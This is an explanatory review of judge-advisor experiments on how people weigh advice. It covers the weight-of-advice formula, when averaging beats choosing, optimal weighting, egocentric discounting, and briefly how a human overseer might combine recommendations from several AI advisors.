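# How people weigh conflicting advice: judge-advisor experiments and the case of several AI advisors

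## The judge-advisor experiment and how the use of advice is measured

The judge-advisor system is an experimental method for studying how people use advice. One participant, the judge, answers a question, such as the year of a historical event or the distance between two cities. An advisor gives another answer, and the judge then settles on a final one. Researchers compare the judge's first and final answers to measure how far the advice moved the judge's decision and whether the decision improved. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the method. Thirty years later it was still the predominant design for experiments on advice, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022)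 pooled 129 separate datasets from such experiments, covering 17,296 people.

*The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) recounts Sniezek and Buckley's argument that advice fit neither of two large existing literatures, one on groups and the other on individuals who decide alone. When a patient asks two doctors about an operation, the doctors contribute opinions, but the patient alone makes the decision and lives with it. In a discussion among equals, the answer can depend not only on what each member thinks but also on who talks longest or gives way first. The judge-advisor system removes most of these social influences, so researchers can isolate the effect of the advice itself. In the Delphi method, group members see one another's estimates and revise their own over repeated rounds until they agree, whereas the judge in a judge-advisor system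 doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone.

The same division of roles appears when people work with AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an employee who gets a recommendation from a company's decision-support system and then asks a personal assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for a second opinion. An overseer, a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what AI systems do, may get advice from several AI advisors at once. This raises the question of whether the overseer would combine their advice well or follow whichever advisor sounded most confident.

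### One trial, step by step

The experiments in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) show the usual procedure. In the first, 30 students used computers to estimate the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, they typed a best estimate and a low and high figure meant to have a 95 percent chance of containing the true date between them.

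The students then saw the same 15 questions again, this time with their own earlier answer on screen beside an advisor's estimate. In Yaniv's sample trial, the student had dated the canal to 1905, and "advisor K" dated it to 1830. Each student typed a final estimate and was free to use or ignore the advice.

The computer drew each piece of Advisor K's advice at random from 50 estimates that students had given in an earlier study, so judges and advisors came from the same population and were about equally good at the task. Every final estimate with a better than average accuracy score earned the judge one shekel, about 30 US cents at the time. The bonus gave judges a reason to use the advice when it could improve their estimates. Yaniv never showed the judges the correct dates.

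Other researchers vary nearly every part of this procedure. Many don't pay participants for accuracy. The advisor can also be an algorithm. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people judged how much of a display was blue and how much orange, saw a bot's recommendation and answered again. They saw the true proportion after each trial, so over time they could learn how accurate the bot was and how accurate they were themselves. Some experimenters skip the first estimate, as *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) notes, so they have no starting point from which to measure a shift.

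It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Treffenstädt points out that in many of the experiments the advisor is only a series of numbers on a screen and cannot object, insist or refuse to help next time. A judge facing a live colleague might move a little toward the advice out of courtesy. An AI assistant that defends its answer when questioned also differs from an advisor that is only numbers. Researchers observe advice in real organizations too, but Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues found in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* that this field research and the laboratory experiments are two distinct bodies of research.

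### The weight of advice

For numerical questions, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 200, hears 300 from the advisor and settles on 230. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 units between the two opinions, which gives a weight of 0.30. The final estimate is therefore 70 percent of the judge's own number plus 30 percent of the advisor's. A weight of 0 means that the judge kept the first estimate, 0.5 that the judge weighted both opinions equally, and 1 that the judge adopted the advice completely. The same formula applies when the advice is lower than the first estimate. A student who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, heard 1830 and changed the answer to 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.27, which is close to the average that experimenters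 usually find.

The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the judge, not whether it deserved that much influence. Schultze and Chen designed a task in which the best weight is known. The judge and advisor each receive several imperfect measurements of a hidden value. If both receive the same number, the best weight is 0.5; if the advisor receives more, the judge should move further toward the advice. When the judge estimates dates or distances, nobody knows the right weight beforehand, so researchers also compare the judge's errors before and after the advice.

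If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The formula therefore can't measure the influence of advice on a judge who grows more certain after hearing an advisor agree, even though that judge has clearly used the advice. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the weight can be extreme. If a judge says 200, hears 202 and settles on 190, the weight is −5. Averaging that with nine ordinary trials at 0.30 gives −0.23, which wrongly suggests that the judge generally moves away from advice.

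Yaniv treated the weight as well defined only when the final estimate lay between the first estimate and the advice, which held in over 95 percent of cases. Researchers often set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) reports an experiment that did this, as earlier research on advice from machines had. In the experiment, people worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a goal and then saw the mean of 20 answers from an early GPT model. Limiting the weights keeps a few unusual trials from dominating the results, but it also makes a judge who moved away from the advice look the same as one who ignored it.

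An average weight can hide how a person uses advice, even when each individual weight is valid. Love and colleagues explain that a person who ignores the advice on 70 percent of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30 percent has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In Yaniv's first experiment the mean was 0.27, yet 22 percent of the individual answers had a weight of about 0.7 or more. Love and colleagues therefore plotted, for each person, the size of the shift against the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who compromises consistently produces a single sloping line, while someone who alternates between ignoring and adopting advice produces two lines, one flat and one steep.

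With two advisors, a single trial cannot show how much weight the judge gave each one. Suppose the judge starts at 200, one advisor says 300, the other says 260, and the judge finishes at 240. The judge may have moved 40 percent of the way to the first advisor and ignored the second, moved two thirds of the way to the second and ignored the first, or done something in between. Researchers need many trials to separate these possibilities, so Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a weighted rule to the rounds in which people saw two AI recommendations. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, favor statistical fitting more generally, arguing that the ratio formulas pose several measurement problems and tie researchers to one experimental design.

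The formula also doesn't capture what people learn from earlier advice, because it treats each question separately. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate distances between European capitals. Those who received advice ended with an average error of 43 percent of the true distance, against 71 percent for those who received none. But the advised students' first estimates, made before they saw the advice on that question, already had an average error of only 47 percent, apparently because earlier advice had taught them what a plausible distance looked like. Only about 5 points of the 28-point advantage came from the shift that the weight of advice measures, though the exact split is uncertain because errors varied enormously in the group without advice.

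### Scoring yes/no answers

Many decisions have no halfway point. A radiologist calls a growth cancerous or not, and an overseer approves an action or blocks it. Treffenstädt and Chang both describe the usual score for such choices as the share of final answers that match the advice. This score can overstate the advisor's influence, since a judge who was going to say yes anyway counts as having followed the advice to say yes. A stricter method uses only cases where the advice contradicts the judge's first answer and counts how often the judge switches. Love and colleagues argue that this is still coarse, because a single answer shows only whether the person switched and doesn't distinguish someone who nearly did from someone who never wavered.

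A count of switches also doesn't show whether the advice was correct. Two judges who each disagree with an advisor on 30 yes/no cases and switch 15 times have the same count, even if one switched to correct advice more often. Researchers therefore need to measure how often judges who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often judges who started out right keep their answer against wrong advice. A low first figure indicates underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and a low second figure indicates overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice.

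| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the advisor is right (20 cases) | 15 | 5 |
| Switches when the advisor is wrong (10 cases) | 0 | 10 |
| Total switches | 15 | 15 |
| Change in number of correct answers | +15 | −5 |

Both judges have a switching rate of 50 percent, but Judge A has gained a great deal from the advisor and Judge B would have done better alone. Neither figure covers cases where judge and advisor make the same mistake from the start, because they have no disagreement to resolve and the mistake remains.

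Asking judges how confident they are recovers some of the lost detail. Chang cites the reviewers Bonaccio and Dalal, who suggest combining changes of choice with changes in confidence. A judge who sticks with "yes" but drops from 90 percent sure to 60 has taken the advice into account.

### Calibration

Advisors also state their confidence, and a judge needs to know how far to trust it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. An advisor who claims to be 80 percent sure of each of 50 answers is well calibrated if 40 are correct and overconfident if only 30 are. Calibration also applies to ranges. Yaniv's students answered 15 questions with ranges meant to contain the true date 95 percent of the time, so a well-calibrated student's ranges would have contained it on about 14 of them.

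An advisor's confidence is useful to a judge if it rises and falls with the chance of being right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An advisor who answered yes/no questions by tossing a coin, and always claimed to be 50 percent sure, would be perfectly calibrated and no help at all. Human confidence tracks accuracy only in part. Ruscio (2000), writing on clinical prediction, observes that people are usually more confident in their predictions than their accuracy merits. Yaniv notes the same overconfidence, but adds that people often feel surer about easy questions than about hard ones. So advisors who say they are 90 percent sure may be right less than 90 percent of the time, but still be right more often than when they say they are less sure.

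Writers on automation also use "calibration" to describe the person receiving advice rather than the advisor. Love and colleagues call a person's trust in a machine calibrated when the person relies on it neither more nor less than its performance warrants.

### Bias and random error

Why should a second opinion help at all, if the advisor knows no more than the judge? Yaniv's answer starts from a simple model in which any estimate is the sum of three parts:

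estimate = truth + bias + random error

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as dating events too late. Random error is the error that remains, which makes some estimates too high and others too low.

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. The judge who said 1905 was 36 years too late, and advisor K, who said 1830, was 39 years too early. The midpoint of their guesses, 1867.5, is only a year and a half off. If the advisor had said 1944 instead, both guesses would have been too late, and the midpoint, 1924.5, would have been worse than the judge's own guess. Averaging cancels errors when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, but when both fall on the same side, the midpoint is off by the average of the two errors.

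Over many questions, the effect of averaging is predictable. Suppose everyone has the same bias of 20 units, plus random errors that are independent between people and have a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 30. One person's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is then √(20² + 30²), or about 36. Averaging two people's answers halves the squared random part, which lowers the typical error to about 29. Averaging ten lowers it to about 22. Adding more people can't lower it below 20, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias they share.

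Averaging can reduce bias as well as random error. If one person dates events 20 years too late and another 20 years too early, their biases cancel, which is why Schultze and colleagues write that combining independent opinions can reduce even systematic errors. But if two advisors looked up the same misprinted date, averaging their answers will not remove the error, even if it is accidental.

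## Averaging, choosing or weighting two opinions

A judge with two estimates can average them, choose one, or weight them unequally, favoring the one that seems more reliable. The weight of advice is 0.5 for averaging, 0 or 1 for choosing, and any other value between 0 and 1 for weighting. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, trace the case for choosing back to Plato's Socrates, who argued that "a good decision is based on knowledge and not on numbers", so one should find the person who knows and ignore everyone else. The statistical case for choosing is weaker than this argument suggests.

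### Why averaging works

In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on either side of it, as the two guesses about the Suez Canal did. If the truth is 100 and two people estimate 90 and 114, their mean error is 12, but the average of their estimates misses by only 2. If they estimate 90 and 80 instead, the average misses by 15, the same as their mean error, so averaging does no worse than picking one of the two at random would on average.

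The error of the average is therefore never larger than the average error of the two estimates, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth. The difference is then equal to the smaller of the two individual errors, which is 10 in the example with 90 and 114. The judge can benefit from averaging without knowing anything about the two people.

The average can still be less accurate than the better of the two estimates. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 98 and 120, the average is 109 and misses by 9, while the first estimate misses by 2. A judge who knew whom to believe would do better by choosing that person's estimate, but judges usually have to decide before learning the answer.

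How much averaging helps over many questions depends on how often the two people bracket the truth, with one estimate too high and the other too low. Suppose each person always misses by 10, in either direction. If they bracket the truth on half the questions, the average is exactly right on those and misses by 10 on the rest, for a mean error of 5. If they bracket it on only one question in five, the mean error is 8. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth. Mannes and colleagues point out that the average estimate of several less expert people with independent errors can therefore beat that of a more expert group whose errors coincide.

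### When choosing is better: the PAR model

In 2009 Soll and Larrick proposed a model of when a judge should average and when the judge should choose. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe its three parts, which give the PAR model its name:

- P is the probability that the judge detects which of the two people is more accurate.
- A is the difference in ability between them.
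- R is redundancy, the degree to which their estimates rest on the same information.

An example shows how P and A jointly affect whether averaging or choosing is more accurate. Suppose two people have independent errors and no consistent bias, and their error variances (average squared errors) are 5 and 1. The variance of their average is a quarter of the sum, (5 + 1)/4, or 1.5. Choosing gives 1 if the judge picks the better person and 5 if not, so a judge who picks correctly 80 percent of the time can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. Averaging is therefore more accurate here, even though one person is far better than the other and the judge usually knows which.

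Here, choosing one opinion does as well as averaging only if the judge picks the better person 87.5 percent of the time. If the variances are 9 and 1, the required rate falls to about 81 percent, and it never falls below 75 percent, however large the difference in ability. So if the errors are independent and unbiased, a judge who identifies the better person only 70 percent of the time will always get a lower error variance by averaging.

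Redundancy between two opinions favors choosing one over averaging them. If two people always err on the same side of the truth, their midpoint misses by exactly the mean of their two errors, so a judge who picks the better person more than half the time will have a smaller average error by choosing. If accuracy is measured by error variance, which counts large misses more heavily, the judge has to pick the better person more often than that for choosing to beat averaging.

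Soll and Larrick concluded that judges should average in most cases and choose when the difference in ability is large and easy to see. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a straw poll. Economic forecasting is the opposite case. In January 2006, *The Wall Street Journal* published forecasts from about 50 economists and reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate over the previous six months. For the next six months, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd, so a company that chose him for his record would have done worse on both than with most of the others.

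### The best weight on advice

Soll and Larrick's model compares only averaging and choosing. Bednarik and Schultze asked what a judge should do who can give the advice any weight at all. They assumed that both estimates are unbiased and independent, with normally distributed errors. If the weight on the advice is w, the final estimate has this error variance:

variance = (1 − w)² × judge's variance + w² × advisor's variance

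Moving toward the advice reduces the judge's contribution to the error and increases the advisor's. The total is lowest at the point where a small further move would add as much as it removed, that is, where (1 − w) × judge's variance equals w × advisor's variance. Solving for w gives:

best weight on advice = judge's variance / (judge's variance + advisor's variance)

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advisor's opinion is 0.5, which is averaging. In Bednarik and Schultze's example, the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight is 0.75. The resulting variance is 0.25² × 3 + 0.75² × 1, or 0.75, which is lower than the advisor's variance of 1. Including the much less accurate judge's opinion helps because the judge's errors are independent of the advisor's and sometimes offset them. As long as both people make some error and neither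 is hopelessly inaccurate, both opinions should get some weight.

The formula gives the exact weight for Schultze and Chen's task, in which the hidden value is a region's annual rainfall and the measurements come from equally precise weather stations. An estimate based on six stations has half the error variance of one based on three. A judge with three stations should therefore give an advisor with six a weight of two thirds.

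Once we know the best weight, we can also tell exactly when choosing beats averaging. In the table, the advisor's variance is always 1, and the judge knows both variances.

| Judge's variance | Variance after averaging | Variance after adopting the advice | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
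| 9 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.90 |

Averaging the two opinions is as accurate as adopting the advisor's when the variance of the judge's errors is three times that of the advisor's. Below that ratio, a judge should average even when certain that the advisor is more accurate. Above it, adopting the advice is better than averaging, and at nine to one it is almost as good as the best weighted average.

"Three times as accurate" refers to variance, which is in squared units, so it means a difference of only about 1.7 times in typical error. A judge who is usually off by 18 miles, with an advisor who is usually off by 10, is already past this threshold. The threshold is lower when the two people's errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3 to about 1.7 in variance, or 1.3 times in typical error.

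### What it costs to misjudge the ratio

In practice the judge has to guess how the two variances compare. The cost of guessing badly follows from the variance formula, because the extra variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight:

extra variance = (judge's variance + advisor's variance) × (weight used − best weight)²

If the variance is 3 for the judge's errors and 1 for the advisor's, the best weight on the advisor's estimate is 0.75. Averaging gives it a weight of 0.5, and any weight between 0.5 and 1 is closer to the best one and so does better. To beat averaging, the judge only has to recognize that the advisor is more accurate and give the advisor's estimate more than half the weight, but not all of it.

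When the judge and advisor differ only slightly in ability, a much narrower range of weights beats averaging. If the judge's variance is 1.5 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight on the advisor's opinion is 0.6, and only weights between 0.5 and 0.7 beat averaging. A judge who correctly sees that the advisor is better, but thinks the ratio is three to one and uses a weight of 0.75, would have done better by averaging. Bednarik and Schultze therefore recommend weighting when the judge has at least a rough idea of a real difference in ability, and averaging when the difference is small or hard to detect.

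Judges who are wrong about which opinion is better lose much more accuracy, especially if they choose one opinion. Suppose again that the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, but the judge believes the reverse. Weighting by that belief still gives the advice a weight of 0.25, and the variance is 1.75. Choosing by it means keeping the first estimate and ignoring the better opinion, so the variance is 3. Averaging gives a variance of 1, whatever the judge believes.

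Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting does better across a wide range of conditions than a combined strategy, in which the judge averages when the difference seems to be three to one or less and chooses when it seems larger. The combined strategy suffers because the judge has to guess the ratio, and a judge who exaggerates the difference will choose when averaging would have been better.

Choosing works best in the narrow case where the judge knows who is better but badly underestimates by how much. If the judge's variance is 16 and the advisor's is 1, a judge who thinks the ratio is three to one will give the advice a weight of 0.75 and end with a variance of about 1.6, compared with 1 from simply adopting the advice.

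### What people do

Across four experiments, Soll and Larrick found that judges chose one of the two opinions in close to half of cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest, a little over 30 percent. In a study that Mannes and colleagues call representative, people kept their own estimate 36.1 percent of the time and adopted the advisor's 10.0 percent of the time, so when they chose one opinion, it was their own more than three-quarters of the time. They averaged, defined as using any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, in 17.5 percent of cases.

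A mean weight of 0.3 can hide this mixture, as in Love and colleagues' example of a person who ignores the advice on 70 percent of trials and adopts it on the rest. Suppose this person's and the advisor's estimates are independent and each have a variance of 1. Every final answer is then one person's unaided estimate, so the variance is still 1. An equally accurate judge who moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice on every question ends with a variance of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, which is 42 percent lower. The person who switches gains no accuracy unless they have some way of telling which questions the advisor will get right.

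Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, built a model that separates these cases. They treat the use of advice as a process with two stages. The judge first makes a quick, low-effort decision to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to the more effortful stage of deciding how far to move. The mean weight is then:

mean weight = share adopted + share compromised × mean weight when compromising

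A judge who declines advice half the time, adopts it fully 10 percent of the time and otherwise goes exactly halfway has a mean weight of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.3. This judge has no trouble averaging and mostly needs to decline less often. A judge who compromises every time but moves only 30 percent of the way has the same mean weight but a different problem, which is moving too little each time.

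Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed three earlier studies and found that responses in each clustered around declining the advice, compromising and adopting it, though people differed substantially. Some influences affected which of these people chose, while others affected how far they moved when they compromised. In one of the studies, by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The reanalysis found that they adopted algorithmic advice outright more often, but didn't move further toward it when they compromised. In a study of distances between European capitals, egocentric discounting occurred because people compromised but stayed too close to their own estimates.

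*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026 by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the same model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor experiments. It found that people most often compromised between their own opinion and the advice, and rarely adopted the advice completely. Responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

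The apparent reversal of Soll and Larrick's results is mostly a matter of definition. Helmer and colleagues count any weight strictly between 0 and 1 as a compromise, even if the judge moves only a tenth of the way toward the advice. By that standard, roughly half of Soll and Larrick's cases were also compromises, though most of them were not averages.

#### Does it depend on the task or the country?

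Love and colleagues found much steadier behavior in an experiment where people judged colors with a bot's help. For each person, they tested whether the shift toward the bot's recommendation was a constant fraction of the distance to it, or a fraction that changed as the distance grew. The constant fraction fitted best for 36 of the 89 people in both of the phases they focused on, and for 77 in at least one. The study's title uses "averaging" to mean any stable weight, not only 0.5.

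Love and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier work because their participants made the same kind of judgment about 100 times, whereas most experiments ask about unrelated facts, and because their participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Without feedback, people may switch between strategies because they have no reason to prefer one. The researchers also found that the peaks at 0 and 1 in their own data were an artifact of the usual practice of changing weights outside that range to 0 or 1. The raw weight fell outside the range in 26 percent of their trials, probably because people had trouble placing the mouse precisely. In Soll and Larrick's data, only 4.6 percent of responses fell outside the range, so the peaks there are probably real.

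People can weight advice consistently and still weight it poorly. While the bot was accurate, its average error was 0.75 percentage points, against 3.06 for people's first answers. Using the squared errors as rough estimates of the variances gives a ratio of about 17 to 1 and a best weight of about 0.94. People used 0.57, and their final answers missed by 1.58 points, about twice as much as if they had copied the bot. Compromising near the middle works well for most pairs of human estimates, but this ratio was far above the three-to-one threshold. When the researchers made the bot worse than the participants, the best weight fell to about 0.25 and people lowered theirs to 0.32. In both cases, they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

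The weight people give to advice also varies by nationality. Schultze and Chen gave their rainfall task to 149 German and 142 Chinese students. Over the whole experiment, judge and advisor had equally good information, so the ideal mean weight was 0.5. The Chinese students averaged 0.44 and the Germans 0.37. The Chinese students most often averaged the two opinions, while the Germans most often ignored the advice. Both groups still showed the three peaks.

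An earlier comparison by Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students also took more advice than French ones, but by adopting it outright rather than averaging. Schultze and Chen doubt that this difference was cultural, because the Japanese students' first estimates were considerably less accurate on questions that included the year the Empire State Building was finished and the year Marilyn Monroe died. Adopting the advice may have been a sensible response to hard questions. The newer task avoids this problem by asking about the rainfall in an unnamed region, which nobody can know. However, the Chinese students were about five years younger on average than the German ones, and two student samples are limited evidence for generalizing about two countries.

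Whether the judge already has an opinion may matter more than any of this. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates from other people, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical. Mannes and colleagues report that people combining others' estimates were more likely to choose one instead of averaging when one source seemed more expert. An overseer who reads two AI recommendations before forming a view is in the situation where people average most readily.

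### Why people undervalue averaging

This is partly because many people think averaging doesn't help. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a five-person committee that forecasts attendance at a film series. The best member missed by an average of 10 people per film, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30, the mean of the five errors.

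That would be right only if all five always erred in the same direction. If their errors were independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the average would miss by about 15, which is better than every member except the best. Most participants made the same mistake about the two best members, with 59 of them expecting the average of those two to miss by 15. Under the same assumptions, it would miss by about 11, nearly as good as the best member alone, and the judge wouldn't need to know which of the two was better.

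People who believe that averaging "locks in mediocrity", as Mannes and colleagues put it, have a good reason to look for the expert instead, because choosing seems to them the only way to do better than average. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) note that the statistical fact behind averaging is well known in measurement theory, but its implications are often not intuitive.

Larrick and Soll found that the misconception was common whether they gave participants summary figures about two people's accuracy, showed them specific pairs of estimates or asked about the general idea. It was weaker when the two people bracketed the truth more often and when the researchers made the bracketing easier to see. This suggests that people can follow the logic when they see an overestimate and an underestimate cancel, but don't think to look for canceling errors when they are told only that one person is usually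 off by 10 and the other by 14. In a further experiment, Larrick and Soll traced the misconception partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty working through the possible cases.

They also argue that people get few opportunities to learn the benefit of averaging. Someone who follows one of two advisors will often find out how that advisor did, but has little reason to calculate how the midpoint would have done. Averaging can also look unimpressive on any single question, because its advantage appears only over many questions, and hardly anyone keeps a running total. If the estimates are 90 and 80 and the true answer is close to 90, a judge who happened to pick 90 will beat the midpoint and feel vindicated.

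A false belief about averaging can't fully explain why people favor their own estimate over one that is just as good, since the participants in Soll and Mannes's experiment readily averaged other people's estimates.

### Where averaging is the wrong tool

The discussion so far has been about estimating a true value on a continuous scale, but many decisions are choices between separate actions. If one AI advisor recommends approving the deletion of a database and another recommends blocking it, there is no middle option, and a vote between them is a tie. The overseer can still average their estimates of quantities that bear on the decision, such as the probability that someone still needs the data. The overseer then needs a cutoff for blocking the deletion, which depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a wrongful deletion is irreversible and blocking causes an hour's delay,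 the overseer should block the deletion even when the more reliable advisor is fairly sure that it is safe.

Averaging two numerical opinions is useful only when a smaller error is better than a larger one. If one mechanic says that a part needs a 10-millimeter bolt and another says 12, an 11-millimeter bolt won't fit, whichever mechanic is right.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that advisors share, so it matters whose opinions the judge averages. Suppose the truth is 100 and two good advisors, who relied on the same inflated source, say 118 and 122. Their average misses by 20. A third advisor, who is less accurate but didn't use that source, says 70. Averaging 118 and 70 gives 94, which misses by 6. In this case, adding a weaker advisor with different errors helps the judge more than adding a second strong one with the same errors. Shared incentives can also bias advisors in the same direction.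 Petrenko and Zweig (2026) observe that some business advisors sell the implementation of what they recommend. Two consultants who sell software may agree closely on how much a company should spend on it because they share that incentive.

Petrenko and Zweig mainly argue that advisors can disagree about the same situation because they want different things, such as growth or cash, speed or certainty. Suppose one advisor tells a company to spend $200,000 on marketing and another says $600,000. If they disagree about how many customers each dollar will bring in, there is a fact to estimate, and the average of their forecasts is likely to be a better guide than either one. If they agree on the forecast, but one wants to protect the company's cash and the other wants it to grow, $400,000 may be an acceptable compromise, but it is no more accurate than either recommendation because there is no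 fact to estimate. The judge has to decide which goal matters more before using the advice.

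## Allowing for one's own opinion

People readily average other people's estimates, but they usually give their own estimate more weight than equally accurate advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency egocentric discounting. A judge who knows more than the advisor has good reason to favor their own view, so the term covers only the extra weight that the judge's accuracy doesn't justify.

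### How much people discount advice

Yaniv describes an early experiment by Harvey and Fischer (1997) in which people shifted their estimates 20 to 30 percent of the way toward an advisor's. In another, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), people revised their forecasts after seeing a statistical one. They gave their own forecast about twice as much weight, so the weight of advice was about a third. Yaniv's own first experiment found a similar mean weight of advice, 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

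Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the weight on the advice that would have brought each final answer closest to the truth. These ideal weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave the advice. The advice reduced their mean error from about 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

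The variance formula explains why. As the previous section showed, always moving 30 percent of the way toward equally accurate, independent advice reduces the error variance by 42 percent. Averaging the two opinions would reduce it only slightly more, by 50 percent.

In their meta-analysis of 346 measurements, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.39, somewhat higher than in the early studies. The weight depended mainly on how the researchers described the advisor. People moved 32 percent of the way toward advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37 percent toward those with a neutral description, such as "another participant", and 48 percent toward those who seemed to be high quality, such as experts.

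These differences may be too small. If the high-quality advisor's error variance is a third of the judge's, the best weight is 0.75, and the 0.48 that people use is well short of it. If the low-quality advisor's variance is three times the judge's, the best weight is 0.25, and the 0.32 that people use is slightly too high. On these assumptions, people give expert advice the most weight, but that weight is also the furthest below the best one.

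### What the averages leave out

Sampling error accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation among the 346 measurements. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that the true average weight differs between experimental conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so about 95 percent of conditions would have true averages between 0.07 and 0.71. For example, professionals who estimated the cost of vacations and furniture had a mean weight of 0.40, while one group of students who forecast coffee sales had a mean of 0.68. A general figure of 30 or 39 percent is therefore a poor guide to how people will behave in a particular task.

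Part of the variation comes from the type of question. When the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as a distance, and 55 percent on uncertain or subjective ones, such as sales forecasts. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference, although few of the studies included children or older adults.

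The average is probably somewhat too high. Counting a move away from the advice as zero raises the mean, and Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published. When they adjusted for the apparently missing studies, the weight for high-quality advisors fell from 0.48 to 0.41, and the other two weights fell to 0.36 and 0.29.

A more serious gap is that Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35 percent of the measurements. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a particular weight was too low. A weight of 0.39, for example, is right for a judge whose error variance is about two-thirds of the advisor's. Comparing a weight with 0.5 makes sense when judge and advisor come from the same population, as in Yaniv's experiments, but not when the advisor is an expert or a novice.

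### Why people favor their own answers

In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) conclude from preregistered experiments that people systematically gave other people's information too little weight compared with their own. The experiments rule out the possibility that this happened because people didn't ask others what they knew.

Yaniv's explanation is that judges know their own reasons but not the advisor's. A student who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something that pointed to the early twentieth century, but sees only the number 1830 from the advisor. If people weight each opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will favor their own. People who know more can recall more evidence, so they should discount advice more. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students did so, giving the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for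 the less accurate half.

Yaniv's third experiment also supports this explanation. A computer produced the advice by shifting each student's first answer up or down by 15 to 75 years. Half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. The students gave more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth, even though nobody told them which advice did, so they apparently had some relevant knowledge to check it against.

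Another explanation is that people think they are more accurate than their advisors. A judge who believes that the advisor's error variance is twice their own should give the advice a weight of a third, which is close to what experimenters find. The judge would be weighting the advice correctly given a mistaken belief. People may also anchor on their first answer and adjust too little from it.

#### Separating the explanations

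People in Soll and Mannes's experiment averaged strangers' estimates but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own. People have reasons for their own estimate, believe in their own ability and start from that estimate, so this contrast alone doesn't show which of these leads them to ignore advice.

Soll and Mannes therefore tested the first two explanations, access to reasons and overconfidence, separately. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) summarize the results in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. When judges no longer had the cues they had used for their first estimates, they discounted advice as much as before, which counts against access to reasons. Judges did overrate their ability compared with their advisors', but the discount remained when Soll and Mannes allowed for this, so overconfidence explains at most part of it.

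The evidence against anchoring is weaker. Trouche and colleagues point out that anchoring usually wears off quickly, while people still discount advice after doing several other tasks since their first estimate. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) found that people used advice just as poorly without being asked for a first estimate. However, they may have silently formed one and adjusted from it.

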